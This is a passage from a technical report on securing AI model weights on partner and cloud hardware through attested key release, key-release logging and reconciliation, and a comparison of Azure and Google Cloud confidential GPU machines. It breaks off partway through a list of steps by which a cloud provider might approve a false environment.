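5. Exactly eight different GPUs supplied valid reports. Each is in confidential mode and runs approved firmware, and NVIDIA has not revoked any of its certificates.
6. The CPU and all eight GPUs are on the device allow-list for this site.
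7. The date is before 31 December 2026.

The service refuses to release the decryption key if any statement is false or if it cannot check the statement. Otherwise, it encrypts the key to the VM's public key and sends it. The service records the decision in either case.

A developer must choose how strict to make some of these conditions. Setting a minimum firmware version, as in item 3, means accepting later versions that the developer has never examined. A list of exact versions avoids this, but every update then blocks the key until the developer approves it. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for the stricter practice of validating each firmware or driver update and changing the reference values before releasing production keys.

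The same appendix advises keeping the old reference values when the image changes, so that the partner can revert if the new image fails. This helps reliability but is risky if the update fixed a security flaw. As long as the policy accepts the old measurement, a partner can start the old image, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The developer can store the old values for emergencies but remove them from the active policy.

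Item 6 is not among the grounds for rejection that NVIDIA lists. Without item 6, any genuine chip of the right type can receive the key if its software and settings pass.

Item 4 can also be too broad if one VM runs several programs. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, which normally treats a whole server node as one confidential VM. The launch measurement covers the node's basic software but not the containers that start later. Two groups of containers on one node therefore have the same attestation even if they run different programs, and either could obtain the other's keys. Confidential AI solves this by identifying each workload separately. A container with a different image, or with the same image and different start-up arguments, can get the encrypted weights but not the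 key. NVIDIA's VM design mostly avoids the problem because the image contains only what the VM needs to serve the model.

Even a strict policy gives little protection if the partner can edit the list of approved measurements. In the Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the partner and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register these measurements (called reference values), including those for the developer's own workload. A partner that could do this alone could approve an image it had altered. But the design's trust table gives the developer control of approved measurements. The registration process is consistent with that table only if the service rejects any new measurement the developer hasn't signed.

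### Where to put the key-release service

The developer can run the service itself, let the partner run it, or place it on the customer's premises. The last two options overlap when the customer operates its own servers.

| Location | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| With the developer | The developer sees each request and can refuse the next one immediately | A lost connection or an outage at the developer stops VMs from restarting |
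| With the partner | The service is close to the machines, and the developer has little to run | The partner may be able to change the policy or use the key |
| On the customer's premises | The model can restart without an outside connection | The developer may lose sight of requests and the power to stop them |

Corvex is an example of the first arrangement. The company says that the developer checks the host's hardware and software before releasing any key, and that the owner of the weights keeps custody of the keys. CoreWeave, a larger GPU cloud, says that its customers can keep using their own key systems and require valid attestation before those systems release a secret. A developer that rents from CoreWeave could therefore hold its own keys. But CoreWeave describes protection of data in use as a plan, starting with selected machines, and the Rubin-based servers it names don't reach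 its cloud until the fourth quarter of 2026. On a machine without that protection, decrypting the weights can expose them even if the developer keeps custody of the key.

Many cloud providers already sell key services, so letting the partner run the service is convenient. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, however, that the partner could then bypass the key release policy. How serious this risk is in practice depends on the division of duties on Azure and Google Cloud.

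NVIDIA's VM design puts the key store on the customer's premises, and the developer uploads the keys and the policy to it in advance. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture claims that the developer keeps "exclusive control of model weights". That claim is too strong unless the developer also controls the key store's administration and the store can withstand an attacker in the same building.

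The developer loses several things under this arrangement:

- The customer's site now holds both the encrypted weights and the key. Someone who extracts the key from the store can decrypt the weights on any computer, without a confidential VM or an attestation report.
- The log is in the customer's building. The customer can delay sending it, and an administrator with enough access might alter it.
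- An order to stop releasing the key has to reach the store. If the customer disconnects the store first, it can continue to release the key under the old policy.
- The customer may be able to restore an old backup of the store, including a policy that the developer has since withdrawn.

These risks depend partly on who holds the administrator accounts. NVIDIA says that the developer controls the model-key policy, while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the key-release policy and the reference values to the key-release authority without specifying which company fills that role, so the parties have to decide this for each deployment. The choice matters because NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

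A local store is useful for customers with air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks and so cannot use a service at the developer's offices. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for such sites, Trust Outpost, that keeps local copies of reference values and certificate-revocation data. Those copies can become outdated. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, the GPU will continue to pass attestation at an isolated site until someone updates the copy or it expires.

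To reduce its losses, the developer can run the local key service inside a separate confidential VM, as Confidential AI does, and attest that VM before uploading the key. The customer's administrators then cannot easily read the key or change the service's code. However, if the key service and the model run on the same kind of hardware, one successful attack on it may expose both. The developer could instead split the key so that a VM needs one part from the local store and another from the developer. This restores the developer's power to refuse to release the key, but it works only at sites with a connection.

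### Expiry, renewed attestation and revocation

A developer can put time limits on most parts of the process. A nonce should last minutes, and a token or certificate issued after attestation perhaps hours. The policy can have an end date, as in the sample above. These limits affect only future requests, so a VM that already has the key keeps it after the policy expires.

A restart forces a new check if the VM held the key only in memory. The developer can also require running VMs to attest again at intervals. In the Fortanix example, operators monitor "attestation heartbeats", regular signals that attestation is still working. Renewed attestation can reveal that a certificate has been revoked or that the GPU's state has changed. It is less useful against an attacker who has exploited an approved program, because the measurements stay the same.

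The developer can also disable the key in the key-release service. NVIDIA includes this among its acceptance tests and expects decryption to fail "during boot or startup". A model that is already running can therefore continue until the VM restarts, and the partner decides when to restart it.

The developer can also write the VM's software to erase the key and the weights unless it receives a renewed permission every few hours. This works if the software behaves as intended and the VM has a clock that the partner cannot set back. It does not stop an attacker who has already taken the key out of the VM.

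No method of revocation works on a copied key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so a person could write it down as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing the key protects only newly encrypted copies of the weights. The old key still decrypts any saved copy encrypted with it, and that copy contains the same weights. Replacing the model with a better one does not make the old weights secret again.

Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the partner may replace a failed VM to restore service in an emergency at its site, but the procedure doesn't give it a plaintext key or a way to log in and bypass the protection. If the repair changes a measured component, the key-release service withholds the key from the VM until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

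### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each vendor currently implements attested key release in its own way. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which lets developers state the conditions for decrypting their weights on other companies' machines. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a preview for developers, with a specification, a Python software kit and a public set of 91 tests.

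WCM's protocol closely resembles the procedure above. The workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU's attestation binds together the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and a transport key created for that launch, as does the GPU's attestation if the developer requires it. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If everything matches the developer's approved conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access later, but here too this cannot recall a copied key.

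The 91 tests cover four levels of the standard, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests at each level. They check the protocol's logic against synthetic root certificates, which OPAQUE created in place of the chip makers' real ones. They can catch errors such as a broker that accepts the same challenge twice. But they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports, so a product could pass them all without checking a report from a real GPU. The public demonstration is similarly limited because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation data and a placeholder key.

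OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. If correct, this helps others confirm that the kit matches its source code, but it does not show whether the hardware checks work. The hardware runs are more relevant to that question, though OPAQUE reported them itself. Help Net Security points out that a broker cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one an attacker makes with a signing key extracted from that chip. OPAQUE acknowledges the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

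A developer that adopts WCM would therefore need to test it on the machines where the model will run, and could follow NVIDIA's acceptance tests. The developer first confirms that an approved VM receives a harmless sample key. It then tries an unapproved image, altered launch settings, a GPU outside confidential mode and an expired certificate, and confirms that the key-release service withholds the key in each case. NVIDIA recommends repeating both kinds of test after every update to the verifier or key-release service, because an update that accidentally disabled a check would not interrupt the service and might otherwise go unnoticed.

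## What a key-release record shows and what it leaves out

A developer can infer too much from the log of key releases. Attackers have forged attestation reports, and on some clouds the partner runs the verifier, but the limits described here would remain even if the chips signed only true reports and the verifier applied the policy correctly.

### What an entry should contain

As of June 2026, NVIDIA asks operators of its architecture to send attestation and key-release events to a security monitoring system. Each event includes the VM's identity, the image version, a measurement identifier, the policy version, the attestation and key-release decisions, the time, the verifier's identity and the reason for any failure. The events omit keys, customer data and confidential model names, which is sensible because the partner's staff may read the logs.

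The list does not mention the challenge (the fresh nonce), the identities of the chips or an identifier for the key. NVIDIA does ask for a key identifier when the service refuses a request, but the developer needs it at least as much when the service grants one. Without it, a developer with three models at one site may be unable to tell which model's key went out. A more useful entry would contain these fields:

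| Field | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time | Match the release to a restart or a scheduled renewal |
| Challenge | Confirm that the reports were fresh and that the service accepted them only once |
| Chip identities | Compare the CPU and each GPU with the inventory |
| Measurements | Identify the software release, and later find every machine that ran it |
| VM's public key | Confirm which VM could open the reply |
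| Policy version | Reconstruct the rules in force at the time |
| Key identifier | Work out which encrypted copies a leak would expose |
| Decision and reason | Separate grants from refusals and sort the refusals by cause |

The developer should also keep the original attestation reports, since an entry containing only "attestation passed" can't be rechecked. With the reports, the developer can repeat the check if AMD later revokes a certificate or someone finds a bug in the verifier.

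A complete entry supports the claim that, at the recorded time, the service sent a specific key to an environment that had presented specific measurements. The time comes from the service's own clock. The entry doesn't show that the key arrived, since the reply may have been lost on the way. The environment is a VM on particular chips, and the entry identifies those chips but not their location. If the partner moved a server to another building overnight, the next morning's entry would have the same chip identities as before.

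### One key, any number of decryptions

The key-release service cannot observe decryption, which happens inside the VM after the key arrives. If the VM crashes before it reads the weights, the record contains a key release that led to no decryption. If the inference program fails and restarts, the VM may decrypt the same file again with the key it already has. NVIDIA also allows a VM to write weights to encrypted storage inside the VM if the policy permits it. When the VM protects that storage with its own key, later reads do not involve the key-release service.

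A copied key also works outside the VM, so a thief could decrypt the weights on a hundred other computers and the log would still contain only one entry. The number of decryptions can be higher or lower than the number of entries.

If a service decrypted the weights itself, every decryption would leave a log entry, but the weights are too large for this to be practical. At Google's limit of 64 KiB per request, a server would need about 15 million requests to load a one-terabyte model. The VM would also still receive the plaintext and could copy it, so the developer could not tell from the entries how many copies exist.

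Years can pass between a release and a decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a compromised key service or a quantum computer. Copying ciphertext does not require a key, so it adds no entry to the key-release record. The partner is unusually well placed for this attack because it stores the encrypted weights legitimately and carries the key service's encrypted reply over its own network. If the partner records that reply and someone later breaks the public-key method that protected it, the partner can recover the key, and the original entry would still look normal.

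### Compromise after the check

The measurements in an entry describe software as it was when it loaded. In its announcement *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, criticises most attestation models for verifying trust only at boot. An attacker can compromise a workload later, for example by tampering with the kernel in memory.

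The announced specification, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), extends attestation to the integrity and behaviour of running software. MITRE accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026 and describes continuous attestation as still "largely undefined". Two companies that helped write it, Fr0ntierX and Invary, make products in this area and so have a commercial interest in its conclusion that start-up checks are insufficient, but the conclusion is right.

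Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*. They write that attestation mainly concerns a few components of a system, and that a clever attacker might exploit this to mislead the party relying on it. They propose building attestations in layers. For example, the hardware could attest to a small monitoring program that checks the running kernel. If this worked on a confidential VM, a renewal entry could support the claim that the kernel was still intact at the time of renewal. It would be weaker evidence about the hours between renewals, when an attacker could copy the key in a fraction of a second.

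An attacker may not need to change the kernel if the approved software already has a weakness. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, which released WCM, notes in the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that an approved measurement identifies software without establishing that it is safe. If a program has a function that exports the weights, attestation does not remove that function. NVIDIA likewise lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design does not protect against.

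Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could exploit such a flaw from the host. A VM contains client programs that connect to outside services, including DNS, the internet's address directory. The partner, which controls the network, can answer a DNS request with a malformed message. If the client mishandles the message, the partner may be able to run its own code inside the VM, read the key and send it out. The measurements do not change, and the VM does not request another key.

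An attacker inside the VM can get around a limit on outgoing bandwidth by sending the key to a partner that already has the encrypted weights. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours to leave the VM, while a 32-byte key fits in a single network packet. A developer can reduce this risk by having the VM erase the key as soon as it has loaded the weights. An attacker who breaks in later then has to send out the weights themselves.

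WCM requires a VM to stop serving and wipe its key when its permission lapses. Agentic AI Foundation cautions that changing state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. A log entry that marks a permission as lapsed is therefore weak evidence that the key was wiped.

### Refused requests and separate keys

A log of only successful releases omits failed attempts to get a key. When Siddique ran WCM's public example, the broker released the key for an approved measurement, then refused it for a changed one with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The example involves no real hardware, but it shows the kind of reason a useful refusal entry should contain.

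The reason for a refusal matters because most refusals probably have innocent causes. Twenty refusals after a firmware update usually mean someone installed the update before the developer approved it. A single refusal at three in the morning, from a server trying to start an unknown image, warrants prompt investigation. The verifier may reject a machine before it reaches the key-release service, so the developer needs refusal records from both.

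Requests for old keys are particularly suspicious. NVIDIA calls for retiring old keys when the developer changes the model or its key. Approved machines should stop requesting a retired key once they have switched over. A later request suggests that someone has started an old copy, though the reason may be harmless, such as recovering from a failed update.

Refused key requests mostly expose careless attackers. A careful attacker can calculate an altered image's measurement in advance, see that it differs from the approved image's, and avoid sending a request that the service would refuse.

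Separate keys for each deployment limit the damage from a leak and make the leak easier to investigate. If four sites share one key, a thief who takes it from one site can decrypt the copies at all four, and the developer has to treat every release at every site as a possible source. With separate keys, a stolen key decrypts only one site's copy, and the developer knows which releases to examine if that key turns up somewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies with one key, partly because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under the same key and weights are very large.

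The data keys themselves have to differ between sites. With envelope encryption, a developer could encrypt the weights once and wrap the same data key separately for each site. The log would then contain four key identifiers, but all four sites would receive the same data key. Separate data keys require a separate encrypted copy of the weights for each site. Four copies take relatively little storage, but one key per server would mean 500 terabytes of ciphertext for 500 servers. Separate keys don't help trace a stolen plaintext copy in either case, because the decrypted weights are identical everywhere.

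### Making the log trustworthy

Someone who has stolen weights has a reason to edit the log. The service can sign each entry with a private key kept in a hardware security module, so that changing an entry invalidates its signature. Signatures do not reveal deletions, though, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid. Numbering the entries reveals deletions from the middle of the log, but not deletions of the most recent entries.

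A hash chain links each entry to all earlier ones. The service calculates, for entry *n*:

hash *n* = SHA-256(hash *n*−1 ‖ entry *n*)

If someone changes or deletes entry 400, hash 400 and every later hash change. An attacker who controls the whole service can still recalculate those hashes and sign everything again. To catch this, the developer needs a hash that was saved before the change and that the attacker cannot reach. If the service sends its latest hash to the developer every minute, the attacker can rewrite only the last minute of entries without detection.

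An append-only transparency log lets outsiders make the same kind of check efficiently. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one root hash remains. To prove that a log of 200,000 entries contains a particular entry, the operator supplies at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

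A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to the developer and the other to an auditor. Witnesses make this difficult. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last root hash it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. The developer accepts a root hash only if enough witnesses have signed it. The witnesses receive only hashes and short proofs, so the details of the deployment can stay private. Witnesses also protect the partner, because a developer could otherwise alter its own private log and use it to accuse the partner of theft.

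Where the log is stored matters most when the key-release service runs at the partner's site. It is safest for the service to release a key only after an outside log has acknowledged the entry, but a network failure then prevents VMs from restarting. An air-gapped site cannot do this, so its staff would have to carry the latest hash out periodically, and any entries made since the previous trip could be altered.

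The key-release log should also record changes to the release policy. An administrator could approve an altered image at 02:00, obtain a key and remove the approval at 02:05. Anyone who looked at the policy the next morning would find nothing wrong. If the log records every edit and each release entry includes the policy version, an auditor can easily find the five-minute change.

These methods protect existing entries, but they cannot force someone who controls the key to write an entry. In NVIDIA's design, the key-release authority also audits the releases, so the organisation best able to misuse the key also keeps the record. The developer can reduce this problem by running the key-release service in its own attested VM, with reviewed code that writes each entry before releasing the key. If the hardware security module counts how often it unwraps a key, the developer can also compare that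 count with the number of entries.

Companies are starting to propose common formats for such records. OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, which it developed with AMD, Intel and others and contributed to the Linux Foundation. The company calls it a "tamper-evident record" of what software ran and which policies applied. TRACE builds on the IETF's attestation architecture and on SCITT, a set of standards for transparency logs. A common format would help a developer that works with several partners, but records can still be missing from a tamper-evident log, so the developer also has to compare the log with other sources.

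### Reconciling the log for 500 servers

Accountants check a ledger against a bank statement for the same reason. IETF's *Cedulon* (2026), an early draft rather than a standard, applies this check to payments between software programs. A developer can check key releases in much the same way, as an invented example shows.

A partner runs 500 servers, each with one confidential VM and eight GPUs. Every VM must attest again and obtain the key again each day, or else erase the weights and stop. The encryption of the weights stays the same, since a new data key every day would mean distributing a new terabyte of ciphertext every day. The scheduled renewals alone produce about 182,500 entries a year, so a program has to do the matching. On one Tuesday it finds the following:

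| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers in the inventory | 500 |
| Servers under repair all day | 6 |
| Scheduled renewals expected | 494 |
| Additional releases expected after restarts | 14 |
| Total releases expected | 508 |
| Releases in the log | 509 |

The totals differ by one. A missing renewal and an unexplained release would cancel out in the totals, so the program matches every entry to a server, its chips and a reason. It also looks for servers that the partner reports as working but that did not renew. For these, either the log is missing an entry or a VM has kept running without permission.

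The inventory and the list of restarts come from the partner, which could invent a restart to explain an extra release. The developer can check part of this account independently if the VM's software creates a random launch number when it starts and includes it in every report. After a real restart, the old launch number should never appear again. If renewals keep arriving with both the old and new numbers, two VMs are running. The developer can also check the GPU identities. In this example each GPU belongs to only one VM at a time, so the same GPU should not appear in two VMs that are running at once.

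On that Tuesday, 508 of the 509 entries match. The other records a key released to server 231 at 03:12, while the partner listed the server as under repair. A technician may have been testing it. But the entry also contains the measurement of release 3.1, an old image with a known flaw. The developer had forgotten to remove that measurement from the active policy.

In this case an administrator had started the old image on server 231, received the key, used the flaw to get into the VM and copied the key out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The record did not prevent the theft, but the developer learned of it within a day and knew which key, chips and software to investigate. A more patient administrator could have waited for a working server to restart and then started the old image on it. The totals would have matched, and only the measurement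 would have shown the problem.

Suppose another administrator attacks server 77, which is running the current image, through a flaw that nobody else knows about. He copies the key from the server's memory and uses it to decrypt a copy of the weights on a computer at home. The developer expects 508 releases that day and finds 508. Server 77 renews the next morning with the same measurements as before. Every entry in the record is accurate and matches what the developer expected, but none shows that the weights were decrypted on the administrator's computer.

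If someone discovers the flaw six months later, the developer can still use the log to list every server that ran the affected image and on which dates. That narrows the investigation, but the log does not show whether anyone exploited the flaw.

### How much a clean log should reassure a developer

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, can put rough numbers on this. The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that the developer initially puts the chance of a theft during the year at 5%. In 2% of years without a theft, reconciliation still leaves a suspicious entry, for example because of a mistake in the inventory. And 60% of thefts leave no trace in the log. If the year's log is clean, the probability of a theft is:

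P(theft | clean log) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.030 / 0.961 ≈ 3.1%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imaginary years, 500 with a theft and 9,500 without. The log is clean in 300 of the years with a theft and 9,310 of the years without one. That makes 9,610 years with a clean log, of which 300 include a theft. A year's clean log therefore lowers the probability of theft only modestly, from 5% to 3.1%.

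If only 10% of thefts leave no trace, the number of clean years with a theft falls from 300 to 50, and the probability of a theft given a clean log falls to about 0.5%. The false-alarm rate hardly affects the original result, which would still be about 3.1% with no false alarms. It matters much more when the log contains a suspicious entry. With the original figures, such an entry appears in 200 years with a theft and 190 without one, so the chance of a theft is about 51%. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 2%, that chance would be about 17%.

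The share of thefts that leave no trace is therefore the most important number for interpreting a clean log, and the hardest to estimate. A thief who knows how the log works will choose a method that avoids it, so the share may be much higher in thefts by competent insiders than across all conceivable attacks. The developer can lower the share by removing old images from the policy, erasing keys after use and keeping the software in the VM small. A log may also deter some thieves, which would lower the initial 5%, but the log would not show how many were deterred.

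A developer should also avoid treating successive clean logs as independent evidence. Applying the 60% figure to ten clean logs in a row would lower the probability to about 0.04%, but only if each log were an independent chance to detect the theft. If a key is copied through an unknown flaw in January, the copying adds no log entry that month or in any later month.

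## Who runs the checks on Azure and Google Cloud

On Microsoft's Azure and on Google Cloud, a developer can rent every part of an attested key release from one company: the confidential VM, the verifier, the key-release service and the log. This is the easiest way to adopt the method, but the provider then produces most of the evidence about its own machines. The developer can move some of the checks elsewhere, but how many depends on the machine it rents, because the two providers built their confidential VMs differently.

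### Confidential GPU machines on sale

Azure sells one type of confidential VM with a GPU. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* lists a single size, with one 94 GB H100, 40 AMD processor cores and 320 GiB of ordinary memory. AMD SEV-SNP protects the CPU side. When the VM became generally available, NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability* listed two Azure regions offering it, East US2 and West Europe.

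Google Cloud sells two types of machine, each with one GPU. According to its *Release notes*, an H100 machine with an Intel CPU and TDX became generally available on 31 July 2025, and an RTX PRO 6000 machine with an AMD CPU followed on 7 August 2026.

A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least eleven of Azure's GPUs, so it cannot run on any of these machines. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* also rules out joining its confidential GPU machines into clusters. In 2026, Microsoft said it was still working towards confidential VMs with several GPUs. For now, the standard products suit models that fit on one GPU.

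Google's RTX PRO 6000 machine is easier to rent than its H100 machine because it is available in 36 zones rather than three, but its protection is weaker. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* specifies plain AMD SEV for it, which lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a hypervisor that tampers with the VM's memory. In AMD's design, SEV-SNP also introduced the signed report that software inside a VM can request. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a customer that chose the machine because the customer needs "hardware-signed attestation" of both the CPU and the GPU. A developer should ask Google which key signs the CPU's part of the attestation, because Google may hold that key.

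The H100 machine has stronger CPU protection but restrictive rental terms. Google offers it only as a spot machine, which Google can reclaim at any time, or on a "flex-start" basis for up to seven days. The developer cannot reserve capacity or place the VM on a host dedicated to one customer. This makes a device allow-list hard to use, because the next VM may start on any of Google's confidential H100 hosts. The short rentals improve the record slightly, because each new VM has to request the key again.

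Neither provider supports live migration for its confidential GPU VMs. Live migration moves a running VM, including its memory, from one host to another. Google offers it for some confidential VMs without GPUs, and Microsoft demonstrated it for TDX VMs in June 2026. If a provider extended it to confidential GPU VMs, the weights could move to another host without a new key request, and the last entry in the release record would identify chips that no longer held them.

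### Microsoft's layer inside the Azure VM

Most operating systems were designed to run on a trusted hypervisor. Microsoft says it wrote the paravisor so that customers could move these existing systems into confidential VMs with little extra work. The paravisor is a layer of software that handles the confidential features for the guest, the customer's own operating system.

The paravisor runs inside the confidential VM. SEV-SNP can divide a VM's software into four privilege levels, and Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) shows the paravisor at level 0, the most privileged, and the guest at level 2. According to *Confidential Computing VMs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the guest calls the paravisor to share a page of its private memory with the host, and the paravisor arranges the change with the hypervisor. *OpenHCL*, a Linux Plumbers Conference slide deck on the open-source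 version of the paravisor, lists changing the guest's registers and accessing its memory among the software's functions.

A paravisor with a hidden function could therefore read the weights while the guest was loading them. Memory encryption would not prevent this, because it does not hide the weights from privileged software inside the VM. Microsoft's *Trusted compute base* places everything that Azure manages outside the set of components a customer has to trust. This is fair for the host and the hypervisor but misleading for the paravisor, which Microsoft writes and signs.

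The paravisor also affects what the attestation report proves. AMD's security processor measures the paravisor and its configuration, and a virtual TPM measures the guest's boot process. Azure runs this virtual TPM within the paravisor's protected layer. The AMD report includes a hash that covers the virtual TPM's public key, which links the TPM to the chip. A verifier can follow the signatures from AMD's root key to the paravisor and from there to the guest. The guest's measurements are reliable only if the paravisor recorded them correctly, which AMD's signature cannot establish.

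Outsiders could check how the paravisor records measurements if they could read its source code and rebuild it. Microsoft has published the source of its OpenHCL paravisor, and says the TDX machines it released in February 2026 were the first Azure confidential VMs to use it. The H100 machine is older and has an AMD CPU, so a developer can't assume that it runs the published code unless Microsoft confirms this. Microsoft has since announced work on smaller protected environments, which would reduce the code that customers have to trust.

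### Azure Attestation and Secure Key Release

Azure's verifier is Microsoft Azure Attestation. Software in the VM sends it the AMD report, the virtual TPM's measurements and a new public key. If these satisfy the policy, the service returns a Microsoft-signed token listing its findings.

The VM presents this token to Azure Key Vault or to Managed HSM, which gives each customer a separate group of hardware security modules. The developer has already marked the key as exportable and attached a release policy, which names the attestation service to trust and the findings that the token must contain. If the token satisfies the policy, the key store encrypts the key to the VM's public key and sends it to the VM, a step Microsoft calls Secure Key Release.

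Microsoft's examples commonly require the finding "azure-compliant-cvm", which means the machine meets Microsoft's standard for a confidential VM. This requirement alone is too weak to protect weights, because a genuine Azure confidential VM can run any software its owner chooses. The policy also has to require the measurements of the developer's approved image.

The GPU needs a separate check. In Microsoft's description of the H100 machine, Azure Attestation assesses the confidential VM, and NVIDIA's attestation is used for the GPU. If the release policy covers only the VM, the key store can release the key before anyone has checked the GPU. The developer can prevent this by approving only guest software that checks the GPU before requesting the key.

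The key store receives Microsoft's token but not the AMD report the token is based on. A developer that wants to recheck a key release later must arrange for the VM to send it the AMD report as well.

### Confidential Space and Cloud KMS

Google supplies the virtual firmware that starts each of its confidential VMs. On the H100 machine, Intel's TDX module measures this firmware, and software in the VM can request an Intel-signed report directly. Malicious firmware could alter the operating system before starting it, so the developer must trust Google's firmware too. But the firmware does most of its work before the operating system takes over, whereas Azure's paravisor controls the guest for as long as the VM runs.

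Under Google's standard instructions for the GPU machines, the customer logs in and installs the NVIDIA driver after the VM starts. This is a poor setup for another company's weights, because it depends on remote login and the boot measurements do not cover a driver installed later.

Confidential Space, Google's product for sharing sensitive data between companies, is more suitable. It runs an approved container in a locked-down VM. Lugani and Narjala explain that Google designed it so that the other parties do not have to trust the person operating the workload. They announced general availability of its H100 support in June 2026.

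In the standard arrangement, Google's attestation service checks the VM's measurements and issues a signed token that identifies the container. Google's access-control system exchanges the token for a short-lived credential if the token meets the developer's conditions. The VM then uses the credential to have Cloud KMS, Google's key service, unwrap the data key.

Azure's key store encrypts the key with a public key from the token, whereas Cloud KMS returns the data key over an ordinary encrypted connection to any program that presents a valid credential. Someone who copied the credential out of the VM could use it elsewhere until it expired. The log entry would identify the account or workload behind the credential, but the developer would have to infer which machine had received the key.

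### Who controls each part

The table covers the H100 machines on both clouds in their standard arrangement.

| Part | Who signs it | Who operates it | Can the developer replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU root key | AMD on Azure, Intel on Google Cloud | AMD or Intel runs the certificate service | No, except by renting a machine with another CPU |
| GPU root key | NVIDIA | NVIDIA runs the certificate service | No |
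| Firmware | Microsoft for the paravisor; Google for the virtual firmware; Intel for the TDX module; NVIDIA for the GPU | The provider installs it | No, but it can refuse versions that it has not approved |
| Verifier | Microsoft or Google signs the CPU result; NVIDIA signs the GPU result if its remote service is used | The company that signs the result | Yes, though it still needs the chip makers' certificates and reference values |
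| Key store | The provider vouches for its own service | Microsoft or Google | Yes |
| Log | The provider, if anyone signs it | Microsoft or Google | Yes, if it also replaces the key store |

The developer can replace the verifier, the key store and the log, which together decide whether to release the key and record the decision. It cannot replace the root keys or the firmware, so it has to judge how far to trust the companies behind them.

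### What CENSUS found on Google's H100 machine

In April 2025, the security company CENSUS published *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, a test of Google's H100 machine, which was then available only to selected customers. The test examined whether a customer could attest both the Intel CPU and the NVIDIA GPU. The basic procedures worked, but it was harder to find out what some of the measurements stood for.

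CENSUS built an Ubuntu system whose kernel, initial files and start-up settings were combined into a single measured file. The team predicted several of the CPU's measurements and compared them with the values in the attestation report. One of the four registers for later software matched exactly. The team did not calculate the expected value of another, which was harder to predict because events during start-up could change it. A policy that requires every register to match would therefore have needed more work than this test.

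The measurement of Google's virtual firmware also matched. Google provided a signed copy of the firmware and a tool for reproducing its measurement, but no source code. CENSUS could therefore confirm that the VM had started Google's firmware, but not what the firmware did, unless it reverse-engineered the program.

CENSUS rebuilt from source the program that signs Intel's remote attestation reports, and its hash matched that of Intel's version. It found no official way to do the same for the TDX module, which isolates the VM from the hypervisor. The report contained a measurement of the module, but outsiders had to rely on Intel or Google for the correct value. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel is the signer.

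CENSUS also found that Intel could sign a false report. Intel keeps a copy of one of the two secrets it burns into each processor, and CENSUS concluded that Intel can use it to derive the private key that certifies the processor's reports. Intel could then alter a report and re-sign it without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS called such an event malicious and unlikely.

CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves rather than rely on a verifier's verdict. This protects well against a faulty or dishonest verifier, but it would not detect a report Intel had forged, because Intel could fill in the measurements the customer expected.

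Intel also runs a verifier, Intel Trust Authority. It is supposed to check a CPU and a GPU in one request, but this did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself. A server program in the VM created a certificate, and the CPU's report included the certificate's hash and the client's nonce. After checking that report, the client connected to the server, confirmed that it was using the same certificate and asked it to attest the GPU. Because the server chose the nonce for the GPU's report, the client could be sure that the report was fresh only if it trusted the server program. The program therefore had to be among the measured software.

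The GPU driver was another gap, because the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's measurements therefore have to cover the driver, for example through a measured read-only disk. CENSUS's own test machine installed its drivers with a script at first boot, as many customers' machines probably do, which does not provide this protection by itself.

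CENSUS studied an early version of one machine, so Google and Intel may since have fixed some of these problems. A software update would not remove Intel's ability to sign false reports, because that ability comes from how Intel makes and certifies its processors.

### Could a provider approve a false environment?

Suppose that the developer uses the provider's verifier, key store and log. A provider that wanted the weights could proceed as follows:

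1. It starts an ordinary VM, whose memory its staff can read, and attaches a copy of the encrypted weights.
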